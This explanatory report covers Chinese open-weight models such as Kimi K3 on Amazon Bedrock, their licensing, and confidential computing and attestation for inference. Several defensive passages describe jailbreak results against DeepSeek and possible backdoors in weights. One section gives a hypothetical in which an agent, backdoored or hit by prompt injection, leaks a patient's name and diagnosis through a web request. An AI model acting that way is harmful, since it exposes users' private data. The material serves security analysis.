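# Open-weight models on commercial clouds and confidential computing for serving them

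## Open weights, hosts and trusted hardware

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters outsiders can download and run. The training data is usually not released, and the licence may set conditions. A closed model stays with the company that trained it and partners it chooses, and everyone else uses it through a website or a programming interface (API). Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are closed. Since 2025 the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories, according to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. American cloud companies now run several of them for paying customers, often on the same services that offer closed American models.

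Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data unreadable to the owner of the computer that processes it. It is relevant to open-weight models because a company that uses a Chinese model on an American cloud relies on both the laboratory that made the model and the firm that runs it, and has different reasons to worry about each. Where the model runs, who can read the questions sent to it, how it behaves and how its makers produced it are separate concerns, and a contract or chip that settles one usually doesn't settle the others.

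Cost explains much of the interest in open-weight models. In NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026), Flo Crivello, whose start-up Lindy sells AI assistants for email and calendars, recalls spending more on Anthropic's models than on a payroll of over two dozen people. Crivello estimates a tenfold saving from switching entirely to the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4. Most larger firms are slower to adopt open-weight models. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found that they were still far from the norm in business, though more popular in highly regulated industries.

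### What the weights do

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. They determine what output the model gives for an input, as NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explained in 2024. Training sets the weights by running the model over many examples.

Inference means running a trained model on an input (the prompt) to get an output. Software turns the prompt into a list of numbers, *x*. The machine multiplies *x* by a table of weights, *W*, and passes the result *y* = *Wx*, with some adjustment, to the next table, layer after layer. The final result is a score for every possible next fragment of text. The machine picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Anyone with the weights and enough memory can do this without the developer, meaning the organisation that trained the model.

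Memory limits which open-weight models people can run on their own machines. Kimi K3, from Beijing's Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. The Atlantic Council describes new laptops with up to 128 gigabytes that can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. Even those models fit only after quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would still need about eleven such laptops. Quantisation can also change a model's answers, which raises the problem of model identity, or whether the weights used to answer a request are exactly the published ones. A cloud firm could serve a quantised copy under the same name, and the customer would see only the output, not the weights.

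Publishing a model's weights is hard to undo. NTIA pointed out that users can pass on their copies, and that the developer can neither withdraw access nor see what people do with the model. The legal scholar Christakis notes in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that DeepSeek released its models under the permissive MIT licence. By contrast, Databricks, a data-platform company that offers Moonshot's Kimi models, forbids customers to use the models or their output to build a competing system or to distil one, which means training it on another model's outputs.

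### Four ways to use an open-weight model

The organisation that runs a model for users is its host. DeepSeek is both developer and host of the model in its own app, so it sees everything users send it there. DeepSeek (2026) states in its privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China, uses their input to train its models, and may share data with law enforcement and public authorities. When another firm builds an app on DeepSeek's API, prompts pass through both companies, and DeepSeek leaves that firm to explain how it handles data.

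Moonshot AI's terms are somewhat more protective of users. According to its *Data Usage and Sharing* page, the company stores conversations in mainland China and may train on them after removing anything that identifies a person. It stops training on a user's conversations on request and doesn't train on business customers' data. Those terms cover users in mainland China; the *Kimi Terms of Services* direct everyone else to a separate site with its own rules. Accidents can also expose conversations to outsiders. Christakis recounts that in January 2025 the security group Wiz Research found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with over a million lines of chat histories and API secrets.

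With a managed service such as Amazon Bedrock, the host runs the machines and the customer sends requests to an interface. According to its *Data protection* page, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, copies each model developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team runs and developers cannot enter, so developers see no prompts, answers or logs. The customer still has to consider operator access, meaning any technical means by which the host's staff could read customers' data.

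How long the host keeps a prompt depends partly on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention* guide, customers can choose zero retention for most models, in which case AWS writes no prompts or answers to durable storage. Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 are exceptions because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Unless a customer gets special approval, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may read them, though Anthropic does not receive them. More people may therefore read a prompt sent to these closed American models than one sent to most other models in the catalogue. Even zero retention is only a promise not to store prompts and answers, and does not make AWS unable to read them.

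A company with enough engineers can instead rent graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic) and install the weights and serving software itself. The host then does not routinely handle the prompts. But the company's virtual machine runs on the host's hardware under a hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server among several customers, and whoever controls the hypervisor can ordinarily read the memory of the virtual machines running under it.

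The remaining option is to buy the hardware. When a company runs the model on its own machines, only its own staff can read the prompts, short of a break-in, and Christakis accepts that this ends the flow of data to China. Owning the hardware does not fix problems in the weights themselves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, ran DeepSeek's weights locally in 2025 and tried 17 known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals. The DeepSeek models complied with 94 to 100 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5 to 12 per cent for American reference models. The weights could also contain a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The choice of copy matters too. The firm Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official DeepSeek-R1 weights on Hugging Face, a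 site for sharing models, but it did find altered versions that could run arbitrary code while loading.

### Who wants what

A nurse who types notes into a hospital's AI assistant is the user, and would like the notes to stay private, perhaps even from the hospital's managers. The hospital is the customer. It pays for the service and answers to regulators, and it may want to keep logs that the nurse would rather it didn't. The host wants to sell capacity and catch people who abuse it, which generally requires looking at the data. The developer would like usage data to build better models, but gives it up when others run the weights.

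Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calls the customer company's complaint the Reverse Information Paradox. According to the Atlantic Council, the buyer of a closed model pays for it and also reveals its own know-how through its prompts.

In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers, and an American host that keeps readable records could face the same kind of order. The US government also has an industrial interest in model hosting. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure that secures America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a platform to spread.

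### Data in use

A prompt crosses the network encrypted and can be stored encrypted on a disk, but a processor needs the actual values of *x* and *W* to compute *y* = *Wx*, so the machine decrypts them into working memory. Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data that stays encrypted, but it is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. While the decrypted values are in memory, the operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider's administrative tools can all access them, as the blogger elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, and so can an attacker who has broken into any of these.

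The standard definition of confidential computing is the protection of data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). It comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. A TEE is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware shields from the operating system, the cloud's software and its administrators. Outsiders, possibly including the infrastructure's owner, should be unable to view or alter the data there, or alter the code that works on it. A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Even administrators with full system privileges cannot read what it holds, according to NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?*, a vendor's account of its own product; the company's recent GPUs can join the protected area.

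A remote customer needs evidence to tell a shielded machine from an ordinary one. A measurement is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of the software or files loaded into a machine, and changing one character changes the hash. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement of its identity and measurements, and the customer can check that statement remotely.

Suppose a clinic wants to send a patient's note to a rented server, and only to an inference program that it has approved. An exchange that combines the consortium's outline with one of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's designs would go like this:

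1. Beforehand, the clinic's engineers read the program's source code, build the program themselves and compute its fingerprint, *m\**.
2. The clinic's computer (the client) sends the server a random number, *n*, that it has never used before.
3. Inside the TEE the program makes a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one there. The hardware measures the loaded program, which gives *m*, and signs *m*, *n* and the public key together, using a signing key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
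4. The client checks that the signature is genuine, that *n* is the number it has just sent, and that *m* = *m\**.
5. If all of this holds, the client encrypts the note with the public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

If the host adds a line to the program to record prompts, *m* changes and the client stops. Replaying last month's statement fails because it contains the wrong *n*, and substituting the host's own public key breaks the signature. The host still carries the encrypted note to the TEE, so it can delay or lose the note, but it cannot read it.

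The clinic still has to trust the chip's maker, the secrecy of the signing key, and its own reading of the source code, since a fingerprint identifies a program but does not show that the program is any good. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if one party compiles the program alone, the others cannot be sure that the running version matches the source. One remedy is a reproducible build, which lets everyone compile the code and compare results. The consortium leaves long and invasive physical attacks on the chip out of scope and disclaims any "absolute security".

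### Protecting the data and protecting the weights

A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes three parties who need not trust one another: the model's owner, the data's owner and the service provider. A TEE can provide data confidentiality, which keeps prompts and answers from everyone except the data's owner, and weight confidentiality, which keeps the model's parameters and architecture from everyone except the model's owner. A system may provide either without the other. In one arrangement the paper describes, the provider decrypts the client's prompt before passing it into a TEE that protects the weights, so the weights stay confidential but the provider can read every prompt.

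The owner of a closed model has to keep its weights confidential, because a thief who has the weights has the product. Open weights are already public, so a host of Kimi K3 has only the prompts and answers to hide, and can do without the machinery that releases a decryption key for the weights only to an attested TEE. Publication may even help the customer, since anyone can download the official files, compute their fingerprint and compare it with a measurement of what a server has loaded, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. The comparison requires a measurement of the weight files themselves. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program inside the TEE is a general loader that can run many different models, so a customer cannot tell from its fingerprint alone which one is answering.

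Weights become worth keeping secret again when someone modifies a published model and doesn't release the result. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a company that fine-tunes a base model (trains it further) on proprietary data may count as the model's owner. Harvey, a legal AI firm in San Francisco, has built its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet, on top of Kimi K3, according to *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses* in the Chinese state-run Global Times. If Harvey wants to keep its fine-tuned weights from rivals and runs them on a rented cloud, its position is much like Anthropic's when Claude runs on Amazon's machines, and it must also protect its clients' prompts.

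## Kimi K3 on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon Web Services (AWS) added DeepSeek-R1 to Bedrock in March 2025. It was the first provider to offer the Chinese model as a fully managed service, according to AWS's *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock*, so customers could send it prompts without renting or configuring a machine. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 followed in September. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025), these models were free to download, but Bedrock appealed to customers because it added Amazon's encryption and access controls, and AWS did not share their inputs or outputs with the developers.

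AWS added 18 open-weight models to Bedrock in December 2025, bringing the catalogue to nearly 100 models by AWS's count. Of the 18 listed in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025), seven came from American developers (Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI), seven from the French company Mistral, and four from Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. On 10 February 2026 AWS added six more, all Chinese: DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.1, Z.ai's GLM 4.7 and GLM 4.7 Flash, Kimi K2.5, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) advertised near-frontier performance at much lower cost.

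OpenAI's closed models came to Bedrock later than the Chinese open ones. Amazon added GPT-5.4 in April 2026, about a year after it added DeepSeek's models.

The newest Chinese models took longer to appear on Bedrock. *AWS Deployment Reference* (2026), an online list of which open models run on which Amazon services, found in mid-August that Bedrock had the previous generation of all five leading Chinese families but not yet the current one, which includes Kimi K3. K3 became available on 18 September, ten days after OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In its third-quarter results, published in October, Amazon (2026) listed K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 as additions alongside GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

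### A model too big for most of its users

Moonshot launched K3 on its own platform on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. According to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated K3 comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Demand surged within 48 hours, and Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers to maintain service for existing ones, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*.

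The published files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). For 2.8 trillion parameters, that is about 4.5 bits each, so the official release is already quantised. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre GPU, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need slightly more memory than eleven of them provide. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and a lot more of it when that text approaches K3's limit of a million tokens (fragments of text).

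K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so its parameters are divided into many sub-networks, only a few of which process any one token. NVIDIA gives the active share as 104 billion parameters, under 4 per cent of the total, though The Standard reported about 50 billion. Each token therefore takes fairly little computation, but the machine has to keep every sub-network loaded because the next token may need different ones. A company that runs K3 for itself and has one busy hour a day pays to keep all 1.56 terabytes loaded all day, whereas a cloud firm can share the same machines among thousands of customers.

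AWS does explain how to install K3 on rented machines, in a guide that appears in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*. The guide covers two of Amazon's systems for managing server clusters. In it, AWS warns that models of this size need purpose-built infrastructure, high-end GPUs and specially optimised software. Analysts cited by Reuters expect few customers to take on the cost. In practice, then, most businesses need someone else to host K3, even though anyone may download it.

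### Free to download, not free to resell

Moonshot AI's K3 licence gives anyone the right, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model, subject to conditions. One condition affects cloud companies because it covers any "Model as a Service" business, meaning one that gives third parties access to inference or fine-tuning in a way that lets them control the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

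The threshold applies to the group's revenue from all sources. Amazon's net sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $201.9 billion, and at that rate the group passes $20 million in about 13 minutes. The blog Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" and said that almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

Most other users escape the clause:

- A bank that runs K3 for its own staff is exempt, however large it is, because the licence excludes internal use.
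- A software company that builds K3 into a feature of its product doesn't count as a hosting business, provided that its customers get the feature and not open access to the model. Harvey's legal assistant, built on K3, looks like this kind of case.
- A reseller that only passes requests on to someone else's servers is not a hosting business either.

Under a separate condition, a commercial product that uses K3 must display the name "Kimi K3" prominently on its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Customers who reach the model through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner" are exempt. Neither Amazon nor Moonshot has announced that AWS is such a partner, so a large company building on Bedrock may have to display the name.

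The hosting clause is new. Willison compared K3's licence with Kimi K2's from July 2025, which was the MIT licence plus the display condition. That licence let cloud companies sell K2 without asking Moonshot. DeepSeek's plain MIT licence has even fewer conditions. K3's weights are still free for people who use the model, but the companies most likely to earn money from hosting it have to negotiate with Moonshot.

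The clause requires an agreement but does not mention payment, so everything depends on what the two sides sign.

### Terms that nobody has confirmed

Reuters reported on 26 August that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google to let them host K3. Three people familiar with the talks said Moonshot wanted in return up to 30 per cent of what each cloud earned from K3-related services. The talks were at an early stage and might not lead to a deal. Microsoft, Google and AWS declined to comment, and Moonshot did not respond.

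At Moonshot's own price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30 per cent share would be $4.50. Fortune (2026) put DeepSeek V4's full price for the same number of output tokens at $0.87. A host paying that share would find it hard to compete on price with hosts of models whose licences require no payment, unless customers thought K3 was clearly better.

One of Reuters' sources listed three unresolved issues: revenue sharing, data access, and how to audit token usage. Auditing is an issue because Moonshot sees none of the requests when AWS runs K3, so it has to accept Amazon's token count or find a way to check it. A token count need not reveal what anyone wrote. Data access could mean anything from harmless usage totals to sensitive prompts, and Reuters did not report which.

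K3's arrival on Bedrock three weeks later led some Chinese-language outlets to announce that the deal was done. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026), a short item in the business outlet Yicai, reported on 21 September that the rumoured revenue-sharing arrangement had formally taken effect, with Moonshot's share depending on usage. Two minutes earlier, the Hong Kong financial news service etnet had reported the same in almost identical words in *亞馬遜官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi與海外雲廠商分成模式正式落地* (2026), which suggests a shared origin rather than independent confirmation. Neither item names a source for a concluded deal or gives the agreed share; etnet only repeats Reuters' August report that Moonshot was seeking up to 30 per cent. Immediately after announcing the deal, Yicai describes Moonshot as still "advancing" such arrangements with several overseas clouds.

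Amazon has confirmed that it sells K3, but neither Amazon nor Moonshot has publicly confirmed any terms. Amazon's October results list the model without mentioning a contract. There is good reason to believe that some contract exists, because without one AWS would be openly breaking Moonshot's licence. Outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon pays 30 per cent, less or nothing, or whether Moonshot gets any data in return.

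Microsoft and Google were in the same position as Amazon in August, and a deal would let them offer K3 as a managed service too. Reuters' sources said that Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms, which they did not name. Pursuing the large platforms was politically risky, since the US Treasury Secretary had talked in July of blacklisting Moonshot, but companies mainly adopt models like K3 through them.

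### What customers get for open and closed models

Open and closed models look much the same to a Bedrock customer. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models came under the controls that customers already used for other models. Customers can have Bedrock log each request to their own storage, monitor token and error counts, and see on their bill what they spent on each model.

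Báo Mới's *Amazon Bedrock của AWS chính thức tích hợp mô hình Kimi K3*, a Vietnamese report of the AWS announcement, describes K3 as running in the same secure environment as the proprietary models, with the same access controls, encryption and auditing. A hospital that already has rules about who may use Claude can apply them to K3 without building a second system. Logging is also the same, so if the hospital turns it on, nurses' prompts become readable records in the hospital's account whichever model they use.

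The kinds of model differ more in where a request can run. AWS groups its data centres into regions, and with cross-region inference it may send a request to another region that has spare capacity. For OpenAI's models, a customer can keep requests in one region, limit them to a wider area such as the United States, or let them run anywhere at a lower price per token. AWS's *Kimi K2.5* lists only the single-region option for that older Moonshot model. K3 is available through cross-region inference in every region that has Bedrock, so AWS may process a prompt outside the region that received it. A customer legally required to keep data in one country should check the routing first.

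Price is the usual reason for choosing the open model. In July, Fortune listed K3 at $15 per million output tokens and Claude Fable at $50. K3 was expensive compared with other Chinese models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at $4.40. These were the developers' own prices, and the cost of a job also depends on the number of tokens used, which may be far higher for one model than another.

K3 is also the first open-weight model on Bedrock to offer explicit prompt caching. Customers who repeatedly send the same long text, such as a company's whole code base, can reuse the processing from earlier requests, which makes later ones faster and cheaper. Some Bedrock features are still available only with closed models, such as built-in web search for OpenAI's models and a managed agent service powered by OpenAI.

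The largest difference is that a customer can take an open model elsewhere. If AWS raises its price or withdraws K3, a customer can move to another host or install the weights on rented machines. It can also fine-tune the weights however it likes, but it may not be able to run the result on Bedrock. Custom Model Import, the Bedrock feature for running a customer's own weights, accepts only models whose architecture (the arrangement of layers and operations that serving software must reproduce) is on a fixed list. In August, *AWS Deployment Reference* found that none of the five newest Chinese flagship models was on the list, because of their architecture and not their size. A company with its own version of K3, like Harvey, would have had to run it on machines it managed itself.

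Since 2 December, customers in eligible regions have been able to run Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models in their own data centres, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026). AWS operates the equipment, so customers are not free to copy the models.

### Does an American server keep the data from Moonshot?

AWS and other hosts of Chinese models argue that the Chinese developer never sees the data because the model runs on an American server. This argument has four premises.

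1. The weights can produce answers without any contact with the developer.
2. The host runs them on machines that the developer cannot enter.
3. The host does not pass prompts or answers to the developer.
4. Nothing else in the system, such as code that came with the weights or a tool that the model can operate, sends the data out.

If all four hold, the developer doesn't get the data. This leaves open whether the host's own staff can read the prompts and whether the model's answers are any good.

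**Weights are data.** The strongest part of the argument is the claim that the weights need no contact with Moonshot. Moonshot's Hugging Face page for K3 lists the weights' format as Safetensors, which holds arrays of numbers and a short header describing their names, shapes and types. The format has no place for code, unlike older formats, which could run code as they loaded, as in the altered DeepSeek copies that Protect AI found. The loading software might have a bug that a malicious file could exploit, but the host can fix it.

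K3's weights cannot themselves send prompts to Beijing. Once loaded, they are used only in arithmetic, and no value of *W* in *y* = *Wx* can open a network connection. K3 gives the same kind of answers when the machine is disconnected from the internet. Any leak would have to come from another part of the system.

AWS's documentation promises, for every model on Bedrock, that the model's provider can't access the machines and that AWS doesn't share prompts with the provider. The evidence that this holds for Moonshot and Kimi K3 therefore comes from AWS itself. The promises still deserve a good deal of weight, because Amazon would risk lawsuits and the loss of its largest source of profit if it broke them to its business customers.

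It would still help to see the contract for K3, since data access was still under discussion in August. The 30-day retention for Claude Fable shows that a developer's conditions can change how AWS treats prompts, though even there Anthropic does not receive them. Moonshot probably gets no prompts either, and AWS could settle the matter for anyone who trusts it by stating that its general policy applies to K3.

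**The repository can include code.** Moonshot's page is tagged `custom_code`, and its instructions for Transformers, a widely used library for running models, include the setting `trust_remote_code=True`. With this setting, the library downloads Python files from the model's repository and runs them on the user's computer. The files normally describe the model's architecture, but they can do anything the user's account can do, such as read files or copy prompts and send them to an outside server.

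A firm that hosts K3 itself has several ways to deal with this:

- Its engineers can read the Python files, which are far shorter than the weights and, unlike them, readable.
- It can fix the version that it has checked, so that a later change to the repository has no effect.
- It can run the model on machines that cannot connect to the internet.
- It can use different serving software. The commands on the same page for vLLM and SGLang, two programs for serving models to many users, do not include the setting.

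None of this suggests that Moonshot's code is malicious, but a company that installs K3 with the default instructions has agreed to run a Chinese developer's code as well as its model. On Bedrock, AWS has to vet the software, and the customer cannot inspect how it did so. Custom Model Import's fixed list of architectures is inconvenient for anyone with a fine-tuned K3, but it probably means that the service does not need to run code that arrives with the weights.

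**An agent can send data out.** An agent is a model running in a loop with a program, often called a harness. The model writes a command as text, such as a request to search the web, read a file or send an email. The harness recognises the command, carries it out, and feeds the result back to the model as new input.

Suppose the hospital's assistant can fetch web pages. The nurse asks it to check a drug interaction, and the model writes a request for a page whose address ends in the patient's name and diagnosis. The harness, which is the hospital's own software, fetches the page, so the name and diagnosis are now in the website owner's server log. This happens even though the weights opened no connection and AWS shared nothing.

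A model could write such a request because its developer planted a backdoor that sends data to the developer's own site. It could also do so because someone else hid an instruction in a web page the model read earlier, an attack known as prompt injection. The attacker then gets the data, and the developer may not know about it. Claude and GPT agents are also exposed to prompt injection. The safety of an agent's data therefore depends much less on the server's location than on which tools the customer connects and what those tools can reach.

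The remedy has to be outside the model, because an instruction in the prompt never to send patient data works only if the model follows it. A harness can block connections to unknown websites whatever the model writes. Amazon has begun to offer such controls. In October it previewed Strands Box, open-source software that restricts what an agent can reach and do. AWS Greenlight, introduced in December, enforces a company's rules on an agent from outside the environment where the agent runs, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026). At re:Invent, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that worries about privacy, security and unpredictable costs were keeping some customers from deploying agents in production.

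These controls have limits too. A hospital assistant that can only send email within the hospital is fairly safe, but a coding agent usually needs to download packages and push code to outside sites, and any permitted site that accepts uploads can also receive data that should have stayed internal.

### "Very hungry" for Western models

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, thinks AWS customers care where a model came from, which suggests that hosting on AWS does not answer every objection to Chinese models. Benzinga's *Andy Jassy Says West Is 'Very Hungry' For More Western Open Source* (2026) reported his remark on 30 October, the day after Amazon announced that it had added K3 and GLM 5.3.

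Jassy also had a commercial reason to want more models of every kind, because a company that sells access to many developers' models earns money whichever one customers choose, provided they stay on its platform. On the earnings call, he predicted that within two to three years six to eight models would each be able to handle at least 95 per cent of workloads, and that most customers would use several (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). DoorDash already uses more than one. Observer reported that it uses Claude on Bedrock to answer calls from delivery drivers, and in July Fortune cited a social media post in which its chief technology officer said the company gave "lower-level work" to Kimi K2.6.

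On 1 December Amazon answered with its own open-weight model, Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip business, said in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026) that no American company with Amazon's reputation was providing an open-weight model. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with Amazon's catalogue, which had offered open-weight models from Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI since the previous December. But the largest Google model added then had 27 billion parameters and the largest OpenAI model 120 billion, and an American open model large enough to compete with K3 was still missing.

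Amazon presented Ergo as better value than K3, according to Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026). Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens on Bedrock, while K3 costs $3 and $15 on Moonshot's own service. In Amazon's internal tests, Ergo beat the other open-weight models the company tried but fell short of the latest closed ones. Outsiders cannot repeat those tests because they used private Amazon data, but anyone with enough hardware can download Ergo and run their own tests.

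A model with an American label can still raise doubts about how its developer made it. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) in July that people wanted to know what data went into these systems, especially in health care, government and humanitarian work. Fortune added that even most open-weight developers do not fully disclose it. Downloading the weights lets a customer choose the host, change the model and keep a copy, but the customer still has to ask the developer what data it was trained on.

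## How Amazon's Mantle engine keeps staff away from prompts

Even if Moonshot AI never sees a hospital's prompts to Kimi K3 on Bedrock, Amazon's machines have to decrypt them to run the model. The hospital therefore also has to consider whether Amazon's staff, or intruders who steal an employee's credentials, could read them. Amazon addresses this risk with Mantle, the inference engine (the software that runs the models) behind Bedrock. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, published in December 2025, its engineers deliberately gave staff no technical means to read prompts or answers.

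Cloud companies more often limit operator access than remove it. AWS usually lets employees reach only the systems a task requires, and only while the task lasts, and it logs and audits what they do. Mantle is designed to remove operator access entirely.

### One request to Mantle

When a nurse's assistant sends K3 a patient's note, the hospital's software encrypts the connection with TLS, the protocol that web browsers use for secure sites. The note stays encrypted until it reaches Mantle, so nobody who carries the traffic can read it. Mantle runs in one of the Bedrock team's accounts, and Moonshot cannot access that account.

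One of Mantle's machines then decrypts the note and runs the model on it. To read the note at this point, an employee would have to log in to the machine. AWS has not installed SSH, the standard tool for running commands on a remote computer, or its own equivalent, Session Manager. It has also left out the serial console, a text connection engineers use to repair a machine when nothing else works. Staff maintain the machines through automated tools and a restricted set of commands.

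An engineer who cannot log in might try to change the software so that it copies prompts somewhere else. To prevent this, AWS requires a verified signature on every update before it goes into service. This stops a lone employee from deploying unapproved code, but a valid signature shows only that Amazon approved the code, which could still store every prompt.

AWS also measures the software loaded by the Mantle machines that handle weights and prompts. It uses NitroTPM, its version of a trusted platform module (TPM) for virtual machines, which records and signs cryptographic fingerprints of a machine's software as it starts. These measurements can reveal a machine that started with the wrong software. AWS has not explained which of its systems check them or what happens when a check fails.

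### The Nitro System underneath

Mantle runs on virtual machines. A host's administrators can ordinarily read a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor, and if AWS staff could do that, leaving out SSH would do little to keep them away from prompts. Instead of a conventional host, AWS uses the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath every virtual machine, or instance, that customers have launched on its EC2 rental service since early 2018.

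AWS (2024) describes three main components of its Nitro System. Nitro Cards are devices that handle storage, networking and overall control independently of the server's main processors and memory. The Nitro Security Chip guards the server's firmware (its lowest-level software) against unauthorised changes. The Nitro Hypervisor is a deliberately small program that divides the processors and memory among customers. Anthony Liguori, who later became the lead engineer for Mantle, notes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that it has no equivalent of the all-powerful "root" account on an ordinary server.

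An AWS employee servicing a Nitro machine can use only a fixed list of administrative commands. The employee needs a digital token that works only for specified machines and expires quickly. Quotas limit how many machines one person can affect. The system logs every command, and no command returns customer data.

According to a 2024 AWS post quoted by AWSInsider (2024), the same protection covers instances that use GPUs or Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia.

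AWS calls all this confidential computing and describes it as "always on". The Confidential Computing Consortium's definition is stricter because it requires attestation, and the basic Nitro protection gives customers no attestation to check.

### Contract, design and proof

A customer can have three kinds of assurance that a host's staff will not read its data. The first is a contractual promise. AWS's service terms restrict operator access, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, a presentation by an Amazon vice president (Wilson, 2026). A customer could sue if AWS broke the terms, but only after discovering the breach.

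Amazon designed Mantle without operator access. This protects prompts from dishonest or careless employees, whom a contract may not stop. It also limits what Amazon could hand over under a court order, because a company can't easily produce prompts it hasn't stored and can't read. But customers still rely on Amazon's account of the design, and Amazon could change the design.

The last is proof the customer can check, like the signed statement the clinic's computer verified before sending the patient's note. With this proof, the customer doesn't have to trust the host's description of its software, but must still trust whoever signs the statement.

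Attestation exists inside Amazon, but AWS documents no way for Bedrock customers to fetch and check it, so they have to rely on the contract and Mantle's design. AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* lists customer features such as prompt caching and web search, but not attestation. The new security products at Amazon's re:Invent conference in December 2026 mostly concerned agents, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind*.

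For customers to check Mantle themselves, Amazon would have to give them the signed measurements and either publish the source code or let an independent auditor vouch for each version. Unlike the clinic, Mantle's customers do not have the code, so they could not tell from the measurements alone whether the program discards prompts or saves them. Some other services, such as those built on OpenPCC, do let the user's own software make the check.

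Amazon's engineers accept that security claims need assurance. One of Wilson's slides describes claims without it as "veneer security" and lists an outside review, technical papers and the service terms as the remedy. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that customers of any major cloud should think about independent assurance. Van der Hout said customers still need ways to test that the security controls work when one company supplies both the controls and the infrastructure.

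### Checking a machine of one's own

Customers who rent EC2 machines and install a model themselves can verify how those machines are set up, which Bedrock's customers can't do. AWS introduced this check, called EC2 instance attestation, in September 2025, including for instances with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). Before that, customers could set up a machine that their own administrators couldn't enter, but they couldn't verify that a given machine was set up that way.

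A hospital that wanted to run an open-weight model on patient records could use it as follows:

1. Its engineers build a machine image, the template from which a virtual machine starts. They include the serving software and leave out every means of logging in. AWS's tools compute reference measurements from the image's contents.
2. The hospital encrypts the records and keeps the key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). It adds a rule that KMS may use the key only for a machine whose measurements match the reference.
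3. It starts a GPU machine from the image. NitroTPM records the measurements as the machine boots.
4. The machine requests an attestation document, which contains the measurements and the hypervisor's signature, and sends it to KMS.
5. KMS compares the values. If they match, the machine gets the key and can decrypt the records.

If an administrator adds a login tool to the image, the measurements change and KMS refuses the request. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* describes the hash as covering everything in the image, so any model weights stored there count towards it too. The hospital could therefore check which weights its server started with. None of this works for closed models such as Claude or GPT.

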